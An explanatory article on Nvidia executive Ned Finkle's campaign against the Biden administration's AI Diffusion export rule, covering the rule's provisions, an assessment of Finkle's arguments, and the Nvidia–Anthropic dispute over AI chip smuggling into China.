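# Ned Finkle and Nvidia's campaign against the Biden AI Diffusion rule

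## Who is Ned Finkle, and what would the AI Diffusion rule have done?

Ned Finkle was vice president of government affairs at Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, when he publicly attacked a Biden administration export regulation in January 2025. The "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or AI Diffusion rule, came out on 13 January, a week before President Biden left office. It would have required a US government licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, and capped what most countries could buy. Finkle responded the same day in a statement on Nvidia's blog. Four months later, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

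Little about Finkle is public. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) called him Nvidia's vice president of government affairs. CNAS's *Ned Finkle* calls him vice president of external affairs and lists him as a member of the AI Governance Forum at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The profile is undated and adds only that he attended the University of California, Los Angeles. He was also a registered lobbyist for Nvidia.

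The external affairs post carries some formal power. NVIDIA's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025), a one-page company policy, requires advance approval for certain political activities from the government relations and legal staff, including the vice president of external affairs and the general counsel. In June 2026 Nvidia hired Bruce Andrews, once Intel's chief of government affairs, to run government affairs in Washington, according to Cherney's Reuters article, *Nvidia hires veteran lobbyist Bruce Andrews to head government affairs*. Finkle's author page on Nvidia's blog lists only the January statement, so most of what anyone can say about his views rests on that short text.

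### The chip controls before 2025

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them for most commercial technology. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones, so the US government can use export controls to influence who can build such models.

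The controls mainly target China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces them to worry about "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using commercial advances in semiconductors and AI for military purposes. Before 2018, American firms could sell a wide range of chips and equipment in China. Those sales brought them revenue and helped China develop some competitive capabilities.

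On 7 October 2022 BIS changed course with a rule that stopped Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, treats this step as a landmark in US-China relations. The rule also restricted chipmaking machines, their parts, and chip-design software, so that China could not make its own replacements.

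Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that fell just under the 2022 limits. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, BIS concluded that China could still buy chips that trained AI models nearly as well as the best ones. BIS tightened the thresholds on 17 October 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the revision as an attempt to keep pace with the technology and close gaps that had become clear over the previous year. Nvidia then built another chip for China, the H20, with its performance reduced further.

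Chinese companies could still get around the controls by buying chips through subsidiaries in countries that the rules did not cover, or by renting computing power over the internet from data centres outside China, which is known as remote access. Rules about China alone could not close either route, so in January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls aimed at China and a few other countries to cover sales to countries such as Switzerland and Brazil.

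Nvidia had more to lose from the change than any other company. Fortune put its share of the market for graphics processing units, the chips used for most AI work, at over 80%. Nvidia earned more abroad than at home, and 17% of its revenue came from China, according to figures Fortune (2025) published two days after the rule's release. Earlier controls had threatened its sales in China, and the AI Diffusion rule also covered the rest of its foreign sales.

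### Three tiers of countries

Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) ranked the rule among the administration's most ambitious economic and technology policies. Its text fills 41 pages of the Federal Register (2025). In the preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces, BIS cited Chinese military power as well as the risk that advanced models could support cyberattacks, enable mass surveillance and help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons.

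The rule's operative provisions begin by requiring a licence to export the most powerful class of AI chips to any destination, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Beyond that, how the rule treated a sale depended on the buyer's country.

The top tier held 18 allies: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company located and headquartered in one of these places, or in the United States, could receive chips without a licence or a numerical limit. It had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to outsiders without permission.

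The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would continue to presume that any application to sell there should be denied.

All other countries fell into a middle group that ranged "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). The group included Poland, Israel, Mexico, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union. Washington believed that all their governments had yet to adopt controls on AI chips like its own, according to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

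A company's headquarters mattered as much as its location. The rule treated a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt as Chinese, so Chinese companies could not use subsidiaries to avoid the restrictions, even in allied countries.

### The country cap and the small-order exemption

The country cap limited the total computing power that licensed sellers could ship to each middle-tier country. BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of chip power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8).

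The cap was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 49,900 H100s, which Rhodium Group and the law firm Perkins Coie both round to 50,000. Every middle-tier country had the same cap whatever its size, so India's cap was no higher than Malta's. Washington could double the cap for a government that gave it suitable assurances. The cap applied to total performance rather than the number of chips, so a country that bought faster chips would reach it with fewer of them.

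Sales under the cap still needed a licence. BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval until the country reached its cap, and refuse them afterwards. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards the cap. Gibson Dunn's guide at one point describes sales under the cap as licence-free, but the regulation requires an application.

Small orders did not need a licence. Any buyer outside the bottom tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, after certifying that it was within the limit. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a large buyer could not multiply it through subsidiaries. Sellers had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping, and to notify it before a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, roughly 200 H100s. These orders did not count towards the country cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips.

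Several kinds of chip also fell outside the cap. Rhodium Group notes that less powerful data-centre chips such as the H20 did not count towards it. For buyers outside the bottom tier, an existing exception covered chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards. Another let private companies receive advanced chips to develop, manufacture or store them, so that companies in the supply chain would not need a licence at each step.

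### Validated end users

A middle-tier country could obtain far more than 49,900 H100s if the chips went to a validated end user, meaning a data-centre operator that BIS had vetted in advance. The rule created two versions of this status.

Universal status was open only to companies from the United States and the 18 allies, and it suited large American cloud providers. One approval let such a company build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier, but it could place no more than 25% of its total computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export law for this kind of requirement on the location of computing power.

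Companies from the middle tier could also get national status, one country at a time. The rule gave each approved company its own allocation in each country, rising every quarter from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set these figures about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
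|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that neither kind of validated end user drew on the host country's cap. By 2027, a single approved company could therefore hold more than six times as much computing power in a country as all the licensed buyers there combined. On paper, the cap restricted buyers who could not or would not go through the vetting most.

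To pass the vetting, operators had to meet a strict federal standard for data security, screen staff with access to the chips, and report their chip holdings twice a year. They also had to rid their supply chains of advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in arms-embargoed countries, which in practice mainly meant Huawei. Server rooms could not have windows. National applicants had to show how they would prove that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers, and those from middle-tier countries also needed an arrangement between their government and Washington. BIS promised to decide complete universal applications within 30 days "as appropriate" but set no deadline for national ones. How freely it would have granted them is unknown, because enforcement never began.

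### Model weights and remote access

The rule also controlled the export of AI models themselves. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 computing operations. Companies from the top tier could still hold such weights in facilities abroad that met the security conditions, except in the bottom tier. BIS would review licence applications for companies from anywhere else with a presumption of denial.

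The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. The control covered closed weights that anyone in the world produced with the controlled chips. Gibson Dunn called the scope "breathtaking" and doubted whether BIS could enforce it on foreign developers, some of whom might not know that the United States claimed jurisdiction over their work.

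The rule regulated remote access by putting conditions on the companies that own the chips. Buyers in allied countries and validated end users needed permission to rent out their chips to customers from outside the top tier for training a model above the threshold. Validated end users could still offer those customers access to finished models, or computing power to run them.

### How BIS could act without a vote or prior comment

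Congress had already given the executive branch the power to make rules like this one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to regulate exports to protect national security and assigns most of that work to the Commerce Department. Commerce may keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Changing the list or the licence conditions does not require a new law.

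Most federal agencies must publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before they adopt it. Under U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the 2018 act, export controls are exempt from that duty and from the provisions under which companies usually challenge regulations in court. The act still requires the president to notify one committee in each chamber of Congress before amending the export regulations.

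BIS used this freedom to issue an interim final rule, which has legal force before the public comments and which the agency may revise afterwards. The AI Diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies could use some of its new exceptions as soon as it was published. They did not have to obey its restrictions until 15 May, 120 days after it appeared in the Federal Register, and the main security requirements for data centres would not apply until 15 January 2026. Comments were also due by 15 May, and the official docket records 67.

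Congress can also void a new regulation under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that gives it 60 days to disapprove the rule through a fast-track procedure.

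## What did Finkle argue in January 2025, and how well do the arguments hold up?

Finkle attacked the rule twice in five days. On 9 January 2025, after Bloomberg reported that new chip regulations could come soon, he emailed a statement to Reuters and other news organisations. According to *Nvidia criticizes reported Biden plan for AI chip export curbs* (2025), a Reuters story in Business Recorder, he urged President Biden "to not preempt incoming President Trump" with a policy that would harm the US economy and help US adversaries. He said the plan was disguised as an "anti-China move" and warned that its country cap would push the world towards alternative technologies.

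Finkle's second statement against the rule was a 13 January post on Nvidia's blog. The first was an email, though some accounts describe both as blog posts. In the post, he called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". He also argued that it would control hardware already found in gaming PCs, do nothing for US security and "rig market outcomes". He cited no provision of the rule, named no customer who would lose access and gave no sales figures.

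Finkle's statement praised Donald Trump at some length. It credited the first Trump administration with laying "the foundation for America's current strength and success in AI" and looked forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership". Finkle did not mention that Trump had also restricted technology sales to China in his first term, including chipmaking machines.

The tone was new for Nvidia. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) called the post "unusually blunt" and noted that the company usually left policy fights to trade associations. Nvidia had spent only $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. In December 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declined to criticise new Biden controls on chipmaking equipment, saying that "interactions with the administration have been great".

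Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, suggested that the industry had suddenly become so vocal because a draft had leaked and the government was about to change. Companies had little reason to protest loudly against the October 2022 controls when the same officials would stay in charge for two more years, but in January 2025 they had a chance to influence incoming officials.

Nvidia also had a lot of money at stake. According to Game Industry Library's summary of its annual report, the company earned 53% of its revenue outside the United States and listed the rule among its principal risks. The near-term effect was less clear because, as Tom's Hardware's *US AI Diffusion Policy may harm Nvidia's sales* pointed out, Nvidia was already selling everything it made, so caps might not hurt sales until supply caught up with demand. Nvidia's financial interest explains why Finkle spoke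 up, but his claims need to be checked against the rule itself.

### Secret drafting and "preempting" Trump

The Biden administration denied working in secret. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet that accompanied the rule, describes ten months of contact with industry, foreign partners and members of Congress from both parties. According to NTD's *Federal Government Announces New Export Restrictions on AI Tech* (2025), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters much the same and called the 120-day comment period "an extraordinary step".

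Some senior legislators knew about the draft rule. On 2 January the leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025), Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Raimondo urging her to "move forward with this important action". They accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the rule's complexity. They also wanted it to go further, for instance by denying advanced American chips to any country that hosts a Chinese military base.

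Finkle still had a point about procedure, since BIS asked for public comments only once the rule had legal force. The White House's description of its consultations does not show how much of the text companies saw, or whether their objections changed it. His complaint about legislative review is weaker, because Congress had already given the executive branch the power to write such rules without a vote.

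Heim and Janet Egan argued that the rule made export policy less secretive in a podcast two days after its release, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). Egan is a senior fellow at CNAS, the think tank that lists Finkle as a member of its AI Governance Forum. Since October 2023, buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed a licence for each shipment, and Washington could attach conditions without making them public. Heim's example was Microsoft's partnership with G42, an Emirati AI company. The new rule made the requirements for buyers public, and an approved data-centre operator would no longer need a licence for every shipment.

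As for preempting Trump, Biden left him time to change the rule, because companies did not have to obey the restrictions until 15 May, almost four months into his term. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) noted that the Biden administration said it had consulted the incoming one. Egan thought the rule might help Trump's officials, who could use it as a starting point in talks with industry without taking the blame. But she added that it would stand if they did nothing.

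### Gaming PCs

Finkle wrote that the rule would control "technology that is already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". Raimondo had told reporters the day before that the administration had been "crystal clear that this does not apply to gaming chips".

The regulation mostly supports Raimondo. It defined the controlled chips largely by performance, so the fastest gaming cards could meet the definition. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* suggested early on that the rule might affect the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, but no slower cards. However, gaming cards fell under the exception for chips not meant for data centres, called Advanced Computing Authorized in AGORA's copy of the text. Sellers could ship them without a licence to any buyer outside the bottom tier, and these shipments did not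 count towards the country cap.

Sales of such cards to China fell under a companion exception, which required the seller to notify BIS at least 25 days in advance. That exception existed before the AI Diffusion rule, so it was not among the changes the rule made for the rest of the world.

Nvidia described the rule more carefully to its investors. In a securities filing dated the same day as Finkle's post, it named eleven products that would need a licence, from the older A100 to the new GB200. Nvidia said the list was incomplete, but every chip on it is for data centres except the RTX 6000 Ada, a card for professional workstations. The list included no cards from GeForce, Nvidia's gaming line.

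Finkle's sentence is defensible only in the narrow sense that gaming cards and AI chips share much of their technology, and a performance threshold can catch both. But a reader would have wrongly taken him to mean that Washington was about to restrict ordinary gaming PCs around the world.

### Would the rule have done nothing for security?

Finkle's only stated reason for saying that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" was that it covered widely available technology. The exception for gaming cards leaves little of that argument. He did not address the administration's case, which was about how China obtained data-centre chips it could not legally buy.

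Heim pointed to smuggling through neighbouring countries and to remote access. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi made a similar argument and concluded that the United States needed "a global answer to the PRC's global circumvention efforts". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would make both routes harder to use.

The country cap was supposed to help even where BIS could not inspect. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* interpreted it as an admission that enforcement has practical limits. BIS could not track every chip through every middle-tier country, so it would limit each country's total, leaving fewer spare chips that might reach China. Large operators could exceed the cap only by becoming validated end users, who had to report where their chips were.

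Sullivan also said, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. He told reporters that he did not want it to move overseas as chip and battery manufacturing had. According to Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule treated computing power as leverage that Washington could use to shape how AI spread. He listed the main ingredients of AI as data, algorithms and computing power, and only the last depends on a physical product that a government can stop at a border.

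Egan and Heim, who sympathised with the rule, also had doubts about it. Egan said BIS was reportedly "chronically underfunded" and already struggling with its work, and that giving it a much larger remit made no sense without more resources or better technology. Heim noted that an export rule could not impose security standards on data centres inside the United States, where companies train most leading models. He also thought thieves were more likely to steal model weights by hacking than by entering a building.

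Egan also didn't expect the rule to slow China's own efforts much. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released a strong model, V3, reportedly trained on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips for around $6 million. Enforcement remained difficult long after the rule was gone. In August 2026, Moolenaar wrote to the head of BIS on behalf of the House Select Committee on China that making chipmakers check their customers properly was still a challenge.

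These are good reasons to think the rule might have achieved less than Sullivan hoped, but they do not support Finkle's claim that it would have achieved "nothing". Limits on bulk sales, regular reports of chip holdings and conditions on remote access would all have made circumvention somewhat harder if BIS had enforced them. Nobody can measure how much harder, because BIS never enforced them.

### Did the rule rig the market?

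Finkle had stronger grounds for accusing the administration of "attempting to rig market outcomes and stifle competition". The rule deliberately favoured some companies over others. Only companies from the United States and its 18 closest allies could obtain universal validated end-user status, while a company from India or the United Arab Emirates had to seek approval country by country.

Heim considered this a strength. He trusted Microsoft to run a data centre in the Emirates more than he trusted a local operator, and said the rule had in effect directed the big American cloud companies to build everywhere. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was confident that his company could comply. But Heim accepted that newer and smaller providers would find the security requirements harder to meet. Tom's Hardware expected Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to benefit because they would face fewer serious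 rivals from middle-tier countries.

At least one American cloud company opposed the rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, called it "wildly overbroad" and said it would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80% and hand it to China, according to the Lexington Institute's *Commerce AI Diffusion Export Rule*. The 80% figure is hard to believe because, by Heim's account, most of the world's AI computing power was in the United States, where export rules do not apply, and the rule did not cap sales to companies from allied countries.

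But "rig" suggests a hidden purpose, and the White House was open about wanting "the world's AI" to run "on American rails". The rule also treated Nvidia no worse than American competitors such as AMD, whose comparable chips needed the same licences. One provision, which Finkle did not mention, protected Nvidia by requiring validated end users to remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains. This would have kept Huawei out of many of the largest data centres abroad.

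Finkle also exaggerated when he complained that officials would control how chips "are designed and marketed". The rule required no particular design. But whether a seller needed a licence depended on the chip's performance and intended market, and Nvidia had already redesigned chips for China around similar thresholds.

### Would buyers have turned to other suppliers?

Finkle's emailed warning about alternative technologies had the widest support. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and AMD, said the rule would place arbitrary limits on American sales and cede the global market to competitors. Daniel Castro, a vice president at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, feared that making countries choose between the United States and China would alienate partners and strengthen China's position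 in AI.

The trade groups were more restrained than Finkle. heise online's *New export restrictions* contrasted his post with a letter to Raimondo from ITI's head, Jason Oxman, who worried about disrupted supply chains and lost partners. Two semiconductor groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, complained to Biden about the rule and further measures they expected, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions*. ITI objected to the rule's commercial harm, so unlike Finkle, it did not need to show that the rule had no security value.

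Supporters of the rule wanted American chips to dominate as much as its critics did, but the two sides disagreed about how the rule's conditions would affect demand. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi thought countries wanted American technology so badly that Washington could use it to "pry" them out of China's orbit, while Castro thought the same pressure would drive them away.

In January 2025 the rule's supporters had the better evidence. Heim judged Huawei's best chip on the market, the Ascend 910B, to be at least four years behind Nvidia's leading product, with worse software and limited production. He searched a database of about 800 AI models kept by Epoch AI, a research group, and found that two of the roughly 250 models whose hardware was known had been trained on Huawei's chips. A colleague who searched worldwide for data centres using Chinese chips found few.

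Egan added that countries often complain about dependence without paying to end it. For example, the United States and its partners had worried for eight or nine years about relying on China for critical minerals but had diversified little. She expected advanced chips to be even harder to replace, though she agreed with critics that the rule would damage trust in American technology more broadly.

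Heim said someone should check again in six months, in a year and every year after that. According to the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar argued in a 2025 letter to the Commerce Department that Nvidia's H20, the scaled-down chip it made for China, still outperformed anything China could mass-produce. The committee also reported that he wrote in December that China remained far behind in total computing power and that Huawei's flagship chip appeared to have been made in Taiwan and South Korea. At a House hearing in January 2026, members and witnesses discounted fears that China was about to overtake the United States in AI and worried more that American chips would help it catch up, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

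Moolenaar is a committed supporter of export controls, but his point about scale fits what Heim had said on the podcast by Frazier and colleagues. To compete with Nvidia globally, a supplier would need to make hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips, and Heim thought Chinese industry was weak at producing on that scale.

If Finkle's prediction of backfill was right, buyers in countries such as Poland, India or Saudi Arabia would have chosen Huawei when they could not get enough chips from Nvidia. The cap never applied to them, so his prediction went untested. He would probably have been wrong in 2025, because Huawei's output was limited. Over a longer period the risk was real, and it would have grown if Chinese production had risen and Washington had not raised the cap.

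## Why did Nvidia and Anthropic clash over chip smuggling, and who was right?

Finkle's attack on the AI Diffusion rule left out smuggling, one of the Biden administration's main reasons for extending chip controls to the whole world. Smuggling came up in the spring of 2025, two weeks before companies had to comply, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, asked the Trump administration to keep the rule and tighten it. An Nvidia spokesperson, not Finkle, accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smuggling. Jensen Huang soon added that there was no evidence of diversion, in which legally exported chips are moved to buyers who aren't allowed to have them. Huang changed his position before the Senate in December 2026.

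### Why Anthropic wanted to keep the rule

Anthropic sent its comment to the Commerce Department on 29 April 2025 and published a summary the next day. *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that a shortage of computing power was the main constraint on Chinese AI developers. It quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that Chinese companies needed twice as much computing power as American ones to get the same results. Anthropic expected the gap to widen as American chips improved, and said that by 2027 countries with older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model.

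Some of Anthropic's evidence was weaker than it looked. The company cited Epoch AI figures showing that since late 2021, the computing power used for training had grown about fivefold a year at American labs and threefold at Chinese ones, and inferred that export controls had slowed China down. But Washington did not restrict AI chips until October 2022, so the controls cannot explain how the slowdown began.

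Anthropic also wanted the next generation of data centres to be built in the United States. It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to build on a large scale both at home and abroad, so limits on foreign buyers would steer construction to America. On smuggling, it said Chinese firms were quickly setting up shell companies in third countries to buy chips, and that only a worldwide licence requirement would stop this.

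The summary, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), asked for three changes:

- **A lower limit for small orders.** Buyers in middle-tier countries could get about 1,700 H100s a year, worth some $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic feared that smugglers would place many orders just under the limit. The rule already added together orders from companies with the same parent, so this trick would have needed companies with no visible connection.
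- **Agreements with middle-tier governments.** Countries with secure data centres could buy more chips if they signed agreements with Washington to prevent smuggling and align their export controls with American ones.
- **More money for enforcement.** BIS would get more staff and better tools for monitoring.

Anthropic also opposed any pause in the rule while officials revised it. It said Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips ahead of the 15 May deadline and that a delay would give them more time to do so.

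### The baby bump and the lobsters

Anthropic said in its summary that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed graphics processors alongside live lobsters. Both stories come from real customs cases, but neither involved AI chips.

The baby bump case involved a woman crossing from Macau into the Chinese city of Zhuhai in 2022. Customs officers noticed her odd posture and found 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones under a false belly, according to Mayersen's *Woman tries to enter China with over 200 Intel CPUs*. Anthropic's footnote identifies the processors as Alder Lake models, which Intel made for ordinary PCs. She was probably smuggling them for money. Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022) described a grey market that had grown since the chip shortage of 2020, and noted that people smuggle iPhones into China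 to avoid import taxes.

Hong Kong Customs (2023) reported seizing about 280 kilograms of lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards" from the boot of a car leaving Hong Kong on 28 April 2023. It valued the whole load at HK$600,000, or roughly US$77,000. The cards were Nvidia's, but PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* identified them as Quadro K2200s, a 2014 model that sold for about $160. At that price the 70 cards were worth $11,200, so the lobsters probably made up most of the load's value.

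The full submission offered more serious cases, including a South Korean company that had sent China 53,000 banned American chips worth $12 million. But that is only about $226 a chip, and Anthropic's own figures put an H100 at roughly $23,500, so these can hardly have been leading AI chips either.

A $390 million case in Singapore was much stronger evidence. Anthropic said prosecutors there had accused local firms of sending servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The charges were for fraud, and Reuters, in a headline from the time, attributed the Nvidia link to the media. Still, it was a large, official case that was public before Nvidia replied.

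### Nvidia's reply

In the reported remarks, Nvidia's spokesperson addressed the smuggling claims that were easier to dismiss, but not the Singapore case. According to Fortune, the spokesperson said American firms should innovate instead of claiming that "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics are somehow smuggled" in baby bumps or with lobsters. In a longer version of the reply in Newsio (2025), the spokesperson also said that China had half of the world's AI researchers and that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

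Huang went further on 17 May, four days after the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Bloomberg in Taipei. He pointed out that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, Fortune reported. He also said customers knew the rules and monitored themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025).

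Weight matters only if smugglers have to hide the product on their bodies. They can instead set up a company in a country where the sale is legal, buy servers openly and ship them on as freight. Chinese chip sellers told reporters that they used overseas shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

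Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia wanted to sell abroad with as few limits as possible, and evidence of smuggling strengthened the case for limits. China, including Hong Kong, accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 financial year, down from 13% the year before, according to The Next Web (2026). Nvidia is also paid the same for a chip whether or not a later owner smuggles it, though in early 2025 it had other buyers for everything it could make.

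Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and needs large numbers of chips itself. It complained in its submission that American labs could not get enough chips, and caps on foreign buyers would have left more for companies like Anthropic. The rule also favoured large American cloud providers, including Amazon, which had invested billions in Anthropic, although a trade group to which Amazon belongs opposed the rule.

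### How many chips reach China?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so published totals are estimates from models. In June 2025, CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the central figure, smuggled chips would have supplied about a tenth of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

CNAS extrapolated from press reports of individual deals, running many simulations with different assumptions about the number of smugglers and the size of their orders. As a check, its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable.

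Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and gives a higher figure. It estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90% confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways. It first added up publicly alleged cases of diversion, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

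The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, was 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence because they are not independent. ChinaTalk's began with the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's used part of the CNAS model.

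Even so, the low end of Epoch AI's range is 290,000. Researchers disagree about whether smuggling is large or very large, and none of them supports Huang's May 2025 statement.

### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Courts have confirmed far less smuggling than the modelled estimates. On 17 November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) said that under the Trump administration it had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. It did not say in the statement how many had been found guilty.

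The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accuse people who worked there of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI reads the indictment as explicitly alleging that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Huang made his remark in Taipei during those two months, but the charges did not become public until March 2026.

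Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case, based on a plea deal. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion on Epoch AI's list, but no court has ruled on either allegation. If both failed, the estimate would lose most of its documented basis, though the evidence from sellers inside China would remain.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

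Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia's inspections of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 is grounds for suspicion but does not show where the chips went. Huang later said that customers often left computers in their boxes for weeks or months, which could explain some of the gap. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

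The Department of Justice has confirmed that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police also inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. It has announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

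According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, the New York Times relied on unnamed officials in reporting that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and said a senior official had given permission. The Commerce Department says it handled the case "strictly by the book".

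The confirmed dates alone are awkward for Nvidia. In the same month that Huang said there was no evidence of chip diversion, investigators asked Nvidia for records about a suspected diverter. Nvidia stopped selling to that customer a few weeks later. An investigation is not proof of diversion, but by then Huang's assurance left out important information.

### Would the AI Diffusion rule have reduced smuggling?

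Smuggling happens, but whether the rule would have stopped it depends largely on how smugglers buy the chips. CNAS modelled two routes: shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy in bulk from server makers and send some of the chips to China.

The rule was strongest against bulk buyers. Megaspeed's reported imports were nearly three times the number of H100s that the country cap would have allowed all of Singapore's licensed buyers combined over three years. To keep buying on that scale, Megaspeed would probably have needed BIS, which was already investigating it, to approve it as a validated end user. It would then have had to report its chips twice a year. If the allegations against Megaspeed and the Supermicro defendants are true, bulk buyers account for most of the known smuggling.

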